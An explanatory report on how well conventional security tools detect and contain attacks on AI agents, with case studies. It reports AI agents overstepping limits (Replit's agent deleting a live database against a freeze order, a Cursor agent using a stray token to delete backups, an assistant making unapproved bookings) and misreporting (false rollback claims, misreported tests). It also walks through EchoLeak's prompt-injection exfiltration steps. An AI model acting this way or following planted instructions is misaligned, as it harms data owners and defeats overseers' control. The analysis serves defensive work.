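# Can existing cybersecurity tools detect and contain failures and attacks involving AI agents?

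## What security tools record, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools it is connected to. Companies use agents to answer support requests, change code, install software updates and approve purchases. Many run them behind their existing security products, most of which were designed around human users and conventional software.

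In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, since agents run on the same hardware, software and networks as other systems. But the agencies also warn that security tools for agents have gaps and that standards are immature, and they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

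### How an agent works

An AI agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a surrounding program that does everything else. At each step, the program sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, read a file, query a database or use another service. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a continuous loop of planning, acting, reflecting and improving.

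The text of the current task works as short-term memory. Many agents also have a long-term store, from which the program retrieves notes and documents from earlier tasks. The program needs credentials to use a company's systems. These are secret keys or tokens that prove to a service which account is calling. That account may belong to the agent or to the employee who started it.

Agents can also send messages to one another. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes an orchestrating agent that assigns roles and tasks to other agents, in sequence, in parallel or depending on conditions. Some agents create sub-agents to do part of a job. Developers have written shared protocols for these connections, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links models to tools.

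Everything reaches the model as one stream of text, including the owner's instructions, customers' emails and web pages. The model cannot reliably separate the parts it should obey from the parts it should only read. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows that text as an instruction.

### What each tool records

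Security tools detect problems in a few basic ways. Some look for signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Others apply written rules, such as "raise an alert after twenty failed logons in a minute". Anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour and, according to InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview*, depends on a statistical definition of normal. These methods are much older than AI agents. NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* in 2007 and still has not replaced it. NIST released a draft revision in 2012 but later retired the draft because the comments received no longer fitted the technology or the threats.

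Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on a computer, records processes, files and network connections, and flags or blocks suspicious ones. It uses signatures to detect known malware, and rules or baselines to detect odd behaviour, such as a word processor starting a command shell. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM/SOAR ingestion* is an official list of the records organisations should collect first. Its EDR entries include programs run, files downloaded, recent commands, scheduled tasks and network connections. The only file access it lists is failed unauthorised attempts.

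Identity and access management relies mainly on written permissions. It checks who is making a request and whether that account is allowed to make it, and it records logons, credential checks and changes in privileges. Some systems also compare activity with a baseline of normal use, so a logon from an unfamiliar country prompts a second check.

Network filtering covers firewalls, which allow or refuse connections based on rules about addresses and ports, and web proxies, which forward requests to websites and log them. Organisations that follow the priority list collect records of allowed outgoing connections as well as refused ones. Most web traffic is encrypted, so these logs show where a request went and how large it was, but they show its content only if the organisation decrypts traffic for inspection.

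Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data leaving an organisation and block or report it. They mostly apply rules that match specific content, such as the digit pattern of a payment card, a confidentiality label or the standard header of a private key. They can only check content they can read.

Security information and event management (SIEM) brings these records together. It gathers logs from many sources and raises alerts when events match rules or depart from a baseline. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes much of the work needed to make a SIEM effective. Staff have to reconcile field names, since one product may use "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress". They also have to check that logs are complete. If a company forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the SIEM has a blind spot at the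 other two. Rules need tuning as well, because weak rules miss real attacks and overly sensitive ones produce so many false alerts that staff begin to miss the real ones. The second problem is more common, according to the guidance.

Agents can make the second problem worse just by generating a lot of activity. If a company's agents make 10,000 harmless tool calls a day and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them (a 1% false alarm rate), staff have 100 false alerts to read every day, in addition to any real ones.

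### One support ticket, five tools

Consider a company that runs an agent on its support desk. An employee asks the agent to summarise a ticket in which a customer complains that a file-transfer connection keeps failing. The ticket also contains text planted by an attacker. The agent reads a private key, the secret file that proves the company's identity to the transfer server, and then sends a web request to an outside address. The agent's account has permission to read the key, because the agent sometimes tests connections. The tools might log lines like these:

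| Tool | Line in the log | Legitimate work that could leave the same line |
|---|---|---|
| EDR | Process "agent-runtime", account "support-agent", opened transfer.key, then connected to 203.0.113.20 on port 443 | Testing the customer's connection with the key |
| Identity and access management | Token for "support-agent" valid; read access to key folder granted | Any task that needs the key |
| Network filtering | Allowed: support server to 203.0.113.20, port 443, 4 KB sent | The same connection test |
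| DLP | If it can read the request: private-key pattern in outgoing data. If it cannot: nothing | Moving the key to an outside key-storage service |
| SIEM | "support-agent" read a key file and made an external connection within two seconds | Every connection test the agent runs |

Every line is accurate. No line contains the ticket's text, the employee's request or the model's reason for opening the file.

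The EDR tool might not have recorded the read of the key. The official priority list covers failed, unauthorised attempts, but this read succeeded and the account had permission. Some products do record successful reads, but a company that collects only the listed events would have no record of this one, so a SIEM rule linking the key to the web request would have nothing to match. If the read was recorded, the rule would also fire on every legitimate connection test. A baseline of normal activity wouldn't distinguish the two either if the agent had read the key for dozens of earlier tickets.

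Data loss prevention (DLP) tools have the best chance of stopping an agent from sending out a private key. A key should seldom leave a company in readable form, so if the tool can inspect the request, blocking it is usually justified, whoever asked for it. That decision is based on the outcome, meaning the events an agent causes, such as opening a file, deleting a record or sending data out. Even a correct DLP alert doesn't establish intent, which is what the agent is trying to achieve and on whose instruction. An attacker may have planted the instruction, an employee may have asked for the transfer, or the model may have made a mistake. Investigators need to know which, because other tickets could contain the same planted text.

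Sometimes the outcome looks fine, but the agent reached it in an unacceptable way. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user got the booking, so the fault is visible only when the assistant's actions are compared with what the user had approved.

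The same action can also be right or wrong depending on who requested it. Deleting old logs, for example, could be routine maintenance or part of an attack. In one scenario in the five-country guidance, a company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, as its permissions allow, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group.

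Investigators could settle many such cases with a fuller record. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, includes a sample log entry that links a single tool call to its session, the plan the agent was following, the tool, and the permission that allowed the call. An investigator could then search a session for calls that used a given permission after the plan changed. In the ticket example, that search would trace the web request back to the point where the plan changed from summarising to something else. EDR does not supply this context. *ADR* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on company agents, points out that without prompts and reasoning, EDR tools cannot tell stealing credentials from saving a configuration file.

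A model's written reasoning is evidence of its intent, but it can be misleading, much as an employee's explanation can. The five-country guidance notes that some AI systems have given false information or misrepresented their actions.

### Why people doubt that existing tools are enough

The doubts come down to identity, language and speed.

Agents act under valid identities. The five-country guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because the actions run under a trusted account, the audit logs look legitimate and defenders detect the attack late. Security practitioners call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged party to act for them.

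This problem predates AI agents. Human intruders often use the legitimate tools already on a system, a practice known as living off the land. The Australian Signals Directorate's SIEM guidance recommends baselines of normal user and application behaviour as one way to catch them, but such intrusions are hard to spot and often succeed, according to the guidance. A human intruder may still be exposed by an unusual logon or activity at odd hours, whereas a hijacked agent may keep working from its usual server, under its usual account and at its usual hours.

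The second doubt concerns ordinary language, because a signature needs something fixed to match and an attacker can phrase one instruction in countless ways. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) explains that agents interpret text as intent, so a small planted instruction can redirect an entire plan, and describes harmful sequences in which every tool call stays "in policy". Sotiropoulos co-leads a list of agent risks for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. Some filters try to recognise malicious instructions by their meaning, and the five-country guidance recommends them, but they are an addition to the tools described above. Language also makes baselines harder to set, because identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, so its normal behaviour is more varied and harder to define than a payroll program's.

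The agencies also warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring. In the ticket example, the key is stolen two seconds after the agent opens the ticket, too soon for an analyst to read an alert. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software partly addresses this by running a prepared response when a given alert fires. It can quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke credentials without waiting for a person. But a badly configured SOAR platform treats normal work as an attack and interrupts it. Automation also speeds up mistakes if the underlying alerts cannot distinguish a theft from a connection test.

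These arguments are based on how the systems work, and the agencies support them with hypothetical scenarios rather than measurements. They give good reason to expect failures, but they don't show how often failures happen or which tools would still catch them.

### The records that nobody keeps

A detection surface is the set of records in which someone could notice a given kind of attack or failure. The detection surface for a stolen password is large and well understood. One for an agent would have to include records of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and messages between agents, and organisations often lack some or all of these records.

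Security tools most often lack a record of an agent's reasoning. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that telemetry, the records a system sends to those who monitor it, rarely includes any reasoning beyond a note that the agent finished in some number of steps. The gap is larger with several agents, because an investigator has to trace how one agent's reasoning influenced the next and which agent changed a piece of shared memory. Records of tool calls can also be missing. According to the five-country guidance, tools may operate outside what the organisation monitors, so the agent's own log doesn't show what the tool did.

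Some platforms discard older logs. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, keeps only its most recent logs. Developers cannot search past records or trace a task from step to step, and they get no alert when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Logs are inadequate even on better-equipped platforms. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that tool-call logs differ between agent frameworks and do not let investigators reconstruct what an agent did. The survey attributes this partly to incentives. The EU's AI Act does not require companies to log agents' actions, and operators would pay for the logging while much of the harm from its absence falls on others.

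Companies have good reasons to keep less. Long runs produce enormous logs with much repetition, and prompts often contain personal or confidential material. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes that reveal whether a text has changed), with pointers to the full content. This saves space in the main log, but an investigator can read a prompt only if the company has kept the full text.

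More telemetry can also create a new risk when agents read it. The same paper describes an experiment on agents that manage servers. Crafted requests planted misleading entries in the telemetry, which led the agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

### Common formats in late 2026

Even complete records are of limited use to a SIEM if every product formats them differently. An agent's activity passes through model gateways, databases, tools and policy software, and VentureBeat notes that much of the telemetry crosses product boundaries. Two open projects are trying to supply a common format.

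OpenTelemetry, which comes from software monitoring, defines shared names for the records that programs emit. One type of record, the "span", describes a single operation and can link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover model operations, agent steps and MCP calls, and they have changed quickly. In the version history compiled by Greptime (2026), a database company, one release replaced the field that names the model's provider, another added MCP, and a later one required tool-call records to include the tool's name.

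The conventions are not finished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" there, with no official release, as of August 21. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the same version by default and offer the newest one as an option. Two products can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry but use different field names, and a detection rule written for one may silently miss events from the other.

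The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) standardises the events that security tools send to a SIEM, and it has stronger institutional backing. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that the framework joined the Linux Foundation in November 2024. It also reports that in December 2025 member states of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN body, supported OCSF for ratification as an international standard by June 2026. OCSF now has an "AI operation" profile, an optional set of fields that other events can include. The copy of the schema published by lmodel shows fields for the AI model, the message context and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes).

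OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* builds on the same framework. It treats an agent's tool call as a type of "API Activity", an existing OCSF category for requests between programs, so existing SIEMs can read the event without a new category. But this mixes tool calls in with many ordinary program requests, so someone still has to write rules that treat the tool calls differently.

A shared format makes records comparable but does not make them trustworthy. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems of many agents, notes that standard telemetry has no field tying an entry to a verified signer and no way to prove that a trace is complete. In the ticket example, a company could adopt both formats and still be unable to show that it had recorded every step between the ticket and the web request.

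### Cascading failures, and the difference between noticing and stopping

A cascading failure is a fault in one agent, tool or shared store that spreads to others and causes wider harm, with or without an attacker. The five-country guidance describes a case in which a small coordination flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and hand unclear tasks to one another, until the extra tool calls strain the system. Parts of the system fail, agents fill the gaps with invented outputs, and other agents accept these as true. With the system weakened, one agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system.

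Each message in such a chain can look normal on its own. The signs of a problem are in the overall pattern, and SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* lists several: rapid spread, effects that cross from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions. To detect such a pattern, a SIEM needs records from every agent involved and a way to link them.

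Detection and containment are different tasks, although incident plans often put them in a single phase. Detection means recognising that something is wrong, while containment means stopping harm from spreading by isolating systems, revoking credentials or halting agents. A company can detect an attack without containing it, as when a data loss prevention (DLP) tool reports a stolen key after it has left the company. A firewall rule or a narrow permission may also happen to block harm that the company never detects.

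Containment can itself cause damage when it is based on a false detection. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a defensive agent that mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents treat the alert as authoritative and automatically isolate networks and shut down services, causing an outage at the company.

Switching something off does not always contain the harm either. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that a support agent uses. The agent keeps relying on permission checks made at start-up, so it can still call sensitive account functions. Because the agents share a poorly divided network, the attacker also reaches those handling billing and refunds. Revoking the support agent's permissions at that point might achieve little, because revocation works only if each service rechecks permissions on every request,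 and the attacker can already act through other agents.

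## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It worked much like the planted support ticket in the earlier example. An outsider could email an employee, and Copilot might later send the company's internal data to that outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and there is no evidence that an attacker used it.

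The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both records list the attack as needing no privileges and no action by the user.

### How the data could get out

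When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open and adds what it finds to the model's input. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim Labs turned this search into a leak. In outline, the attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions in its text. The email sits in the mailbox.
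2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something else, such as the company's leave policy. Copilot's search returns the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's text as an instruction. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The request carries the data to the attacker's server, by way of a Microsoft service that the page is allowed to contact.

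The employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image. The attacker could take only what was in the model's input at that moment, but that included the chat history and any files Copilot had just retrieved.

Most of these elements were already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024, in which an email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and put it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The new part was that the user didn't have to do anything unusual.

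### What each control could see

Several security controls stood between the email and the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) examines why these controls failed, using public information and no new experiments. Neither the paper nor Aim's report includes what any customer's tools recorded, so the points below about DLP, network logs and audit logs are inferences from how those tools work.

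Mail filters look for spam, malicious attachments and forged senders. Reddy and Gujral assume that the email contained only text and that a standard filter would deliver it. This is reasonable, since opening the email would not have infected anyone's computer.

Microsoft had also placed a classifier in front of the model to catch instructions planted in outside content. This was the only control designed to recognise the email as an attack, but it labelled the email harmless and let it through, even though it had access to the full text.

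A second filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It could read the whole answer, including the web address that carried the data, but it missed some of these links.

The browser applied a content security policy, a list of sites from which a page may load images. Such a policy checks where a request is going, but not whether the rest of the address contains a secret. This one blocked images from the attacker's own server, but its list had more than two dozen entries, most of them Microsoft's, and one of the permitted services relayed the request to the outside.

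DLP could have acted when the data left or when Copilot first read it. As the data left, even a tool that could read a request to a trusted Microsoft address would have found no pattern to match in, say, a paragraph about an unannounced merger. Reddy and Gujral mark this kind of outgoing monitoring as failing against the zero-click leak in their theoretical table of defences.

A company could have kept some files away from Copilot. In a July account of its defences, Microsoft (2025) notes that a DLP policy can stop Copilot from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels. Such a policy would have reduced what an attacker could take, but unlabelled files and emails would have remained exposed. This is compatible with Ravia's statement that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

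Network logs and EDR would have shown an employee's browser connecting to a Microsoft service, which is routine in any company that uses Microsoft 365. ShadowLeak was a related 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. A crafted email could make the feature send inbox data to an attacker. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the leak could be absent from the records of both the user's browser and the company's computers, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

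Copilot's audit logs hold the most relevant evidence. According to Microsoft's documentation, each record lists the user, the time, and the files and emails that Copilot accessed, and flags any item in which Microsoft detected an injection. If the classifier missed the injection, the email would not be flagged, and the record would look like those for many ordinary questions, which also list an outside email alongside internal documents.

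An investigator who already suspected a leak might have got further by searching Copilot's full responses for strange web addresses. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Office 365 IT Pros, a blog for Microsoft 365 administrators, describes a separate set of compliance records that contain these responses. It also reports that Copilot could use a file without the file's name appearing in the audit record. The researcher Zack Korman made this gap public in August 2025, and Microsoft has since closed it.

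Even good logs may leave out the text that misled the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against agents, warns that manipulated input may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident. It recommends storing everything the model was given, and the source of each piece, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

### How Microsoft learned of the flaw and fixed it

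Aim Labs discovered the flaw by looking for weaknesses in Copilot, not through an alert from a security tool. It built a working demonstration and reported the flaw privately. Reddy and Gujral's timeline shows partial repairs by April 2025, a full fix on Microsoft's servers in May, and publication on June 11. Customers had nothing to install, but they also had no way to know about the flaw during the roughly four months between the report and the fix.

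Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft could check this better than its customers could, because stolen data would have passed through one of Microsoft's own services. Customers would have struggled to tell an attack from normal use in their own logs, so a lack of customer reports is weak evidence by itself that no attack occurred.

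### Why a filter cannot fully separate instructions from data

Attackers can exploit older software in a similar way by typing a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can largely prevent this by sending commands and values to the database separately, so that it never runs the values as commands. A language model has no equivalent separation. A developer can label part of the input as "data only", but the label is also text, and the model may not follow it.

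A classifier that reads the email first has a different problem, because the same words can be innocent or malicious. "Please gather the latest budget figures" is an ordinary request from a client to an account manager. It becomes an attack only if an assistant treats the request as its own task and passes the figures to someone who shouldn't have them. Ravia says the instructions in the test email could easily have been meant for the human recipient. He considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that good examples for training classifiers are scarce.

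A strict classifier would block many real requests from clients, while a lenient one would let attacks through. Attackers can also keep trying. If a classifier catches 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. In practice, attempts aren't independent, because defenders may notice the failures and block the sender, and attackers can learn from them.

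Microsoft accepts that its filters have this limit. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its classifier is probabilistic, and so is "Spotlighting", which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Microsoft describes detecting injections with certainty as an open research problem. To test defences against people who adapt their attacks, it ran a public contest in which more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 attack prompts.

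Other detectors compare an agent's actions with the user's request, so they can flag actions that depart from the task even when the planted text looks harmless. But they too have to infer what the user meant.

### Limiting what the assistant can read and send

The main answer to this problem is to make sure a malicious email does no damage even if Copilot follows its instructions, so a company doesn't have to recognise every one. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Willison says these leaks require three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, even if the classifier misses the email.

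In EchoLeak, Copilot needed the private data to be useful, so the practical choices were to restrict the outside text or the ways data could leave. Reddy and Gujral argue that the attack fails by design if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But the planted text still reaches the model if a user asks for a summary of an outside email. Their table therefore lists other measures as stopping the final leak, such as strict limits on the addresses a page can contact and human approval before outside content is used.

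A more flexible approach is to track where information came from. A system could let Copilot read an outside email but block any outgoing request that contains internal data and was influenced by that email. Microsoft researchers built FIDES, a system that applies this idea, known as information-flow control, to agents.

Such limits are more dependable than text filters because they don't rely on guessing what a sentence means, but they still have to be written and enforced correctly. The browser's list of permitted sites was a deterministic rule that worked as written, but it failed because one of those sites could pass data on.

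A later Copilot bug caused a leak without any attacker. Some companies had set DLP policies to keep Copilot Chat away from emails labelled confidential. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a coding error let the assistant use these emails anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, 2026, and Microsoft's service notice is dated February 3.

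Limits also make assistants less useful. Copilot can't summarise a supplier's offer if it can't read the supplier's email, and employees who must approve every outgoing request may start approving them without checking them. Even fairly tight limits would still allow some leaks. Microsoft notes that if an attacker can observe whether an assistant has called a tool, the call can reveal one bit of information, such as a yes or no.

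### Prompt injection in 2026

Researchers have continued to find similar flaws in Microsoft's assistants. Pustozerova and colleagues list two with 2026 catalogue numbers, ShareLeak in Copilot Studio and Reprompt. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reports that one click on a crafted link could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so tools that check links for suspicious sites were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, according to its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

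Microsoft has also found injection attempts outside the laboratory, with more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When a user clicked one, the hidden text tried to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies wanted promotion rather than stolen files, but they relied on the same weakness.

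None of these reports gives a success rate. A disclosed flaw shows that an attack worked against one version of a product, usually one the vendor has since repaired, and the count of hidden prompts doesn't show how many assistants followed them. To estimate how often a current office assistant would fail, testers would have to count both attempts and successes, with the product's normal defences switched on and attackers free to adapt. Relatively few attacks on working systems have been documented so far. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that most attackers still prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords.

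### Copilot's logging and DLP controls

Companies that use Copilot now have more controls than the EchoLeak reports describe. Microsoft's standard auditing includes Copilot's audit records with no extra setup. Besides the injection flag, these records show each file's sensitivity label, whether a policy blocked access to the file, and whether Microsoft detected the user trying to override the assistant's rules. Developers who build their own assistants can also use Microsoft's injection classifier and send its alerts to the same console as their other security alerts.

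Data loss prevention (DLP) for Copilot can exclude labelled files and emails from answers. Two other options, still in preview in the April 2026 documentation, can block prompts that contain data such as card numbers or keep those prompts out of web searches. Microsoft says the label rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and DLP can't scan files uploaded directly into a prompt. Policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, which is slow for containing a leak in progress.

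The control most relevant to EchoLeak lets administrators stop Copilot from using email from external domains in its answers. Employees can still read those messages in their inboxes. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports a test in which Copilot could no longer find an outside message. The block also covers emails that arrived before the company enabled it, so the same question can get a different answer afterward. It treats a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account as external, even if the two companies have formally linked their accounts. The blog suggests applying the block only to likely targets, such as executives.

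The control has been in public preview since June 2026 and is off by default. In November, Microsoft postponed its general release from January 2027 to June 2027, according to the company's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The new date is two years after EchoLeak became public.

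## Harm done with valid permissions: Replit and Binance

When an AI tool does harm with access that its owner gave it, there may be nothing like EchoLeak's malicious email for a filter to recognise. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build and host software from written requests, deleted a customer's live database by mistake. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its AI tools to reach the computers of engineers who worked on its wallets.

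### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. A little over a week into the project, he told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that updates a database's structure to match the program's code, and the live database lost its records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

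The public account comes from Lemkin's posts, which included screenshots of the agent's messages, and from replies by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run the command without permission and had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. It did run the command without permission, but its explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it afterward and "panicked" is what a person in that position might write.

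The agent also told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back the database. He tried anyway and the rollback worked, so a customer who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin said that earlier in the project, the agent had also created a database of about 4,000 fictional people and misreported test results.

Neither man described an alert from a security tool, and it's hard to see which tool would have raised one. A database log would show the application's usual account running a command it was allowed to run. The freeze existed only in the chat, which the database could not check, so nothing stopped the deletion and Lemkin found out afterwards.

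Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. It also pointed customers to its one-click restore, which, like the other two measures, does not depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

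A similar accident in April 2026 involved a credential that could do far more than its owner realised. Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, described it in a post on X. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

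The agent did this with a token it found in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion. One request took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it. The most recent other backup Crane could find was three months old.

Railway's records would have shown a valid token and a permitted request. Crane discovered the loss only after the deletion had finished. Railway later restored the data from its own disaster backups. It also added a delay before deletions take effect in the service that had accepted the request.

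### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

The Binance theft took months to prepare. Binance (2026) traces it to June, when an engineer on the wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then, the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

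In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After two interviews, one of them with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist, the engineer downloaded a coding assignment onto his work computer. The assignment contained malware. It replaced part of a legitimate development tool, and the computer's endpoint security software did not detect it, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

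On October 20, the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose replacement computer held a token for deploying containers (packages of software that run on a company's servers). On October 29, the attackers logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen token to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. A signature from this service authorises a transfer, so the attackers didn't need to steal the wallets' private keys. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any of these keys had leaked.

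The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the victim's AI tool was new, and that the other steps needed no AI. The published sequence of events supports him, since fake job interviews, tampered downloads and stolen tokens are all well-known techniques.

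Even the AI tool has older equivalents. Intruders have long hijacked the software that administrators use to manage many computers at once, because it can reach machines that the intruders can't. But the news accounts don't explain what permissions Binance's tool had or how the attackers used it to reach the other two computers. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool's access was part of the problem. The rebuild doesn't establish that anyone manipulated an AI model, and the attackers may have used the tool just as the engineer could.

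### What Binance's tools could record

Each important step could have left an accurate log entry that looked routine. The entries below are inferences from how such tools work, not records from Binance's logs.

| Step | Likely record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the AI tool, October 20 | An employee's account sends requests from his work computer | An engineer is doing his job |
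| Logon to a wallet engineer's computer, October 29 | Activity under the engineer's own account | The engineer is working |
| Container deployment | Valid token, permitted deployment | A routine software update |
| Transfers | The signing service approves requests from an internal system | Binance is moving its own funds |

In the third step, one engineer's token was used on another engineer's computer, which was a possible warning sign. A SIEM rule could flag that mismatch if the deployment log recorded both the device and the token. The rule would raise false alarms wherever teams share machines or deployment accounts, but it would not depend on judging anyone's intent.

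Binance did receive an internal alert about large transfers, but only after five wallets had sent out 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, and others had sent large amounts of two more currencies. It then started investigating. In Binance's account, the thieves transferred 18,270 bitcoin after that alert, so the company had detected the theft within minutes but had not yet contained it.

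Suspending withdrawals did not end the theft either, because the attackers had used an Ethereum feature that lets an account give a program permission to act on its behalf. Those permissions were recorded on the blockchain and did not depend on Binance's withdrawal systems. Binance splits control of the wallet among several parties to protect against theft, so it had no single private key with which to cancel the permissions, and its staff had to develop a special procedure during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, and Binance cleared the remaining permission at 00:10.

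### Why a baseline of the agent's behaviour helps little

Anomaly detection works well when an account does the same thing every day. Suppose a payroll program reads an average of 1,000 records a night, with a standard deviation of 20 (a measure of how much the number varies). A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations above average, which here means more than 1,060 records. A thief who copied an extra 100 records would trigger the rule.

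Now suppose a coding agent also averages 1,000 records a day, but its tasks vary so much that the standard deviation is 800. The same rule fires only above 3,400, so a thief could copy an extra 2,000 records on an average day without triggering an alert. The company could lower the threshold to one standard deviation above the average, or 1,800 records. That would catch the theft, but if the agent's daily totals followed a bell curve, it would also flag about 16% of ordinary days.

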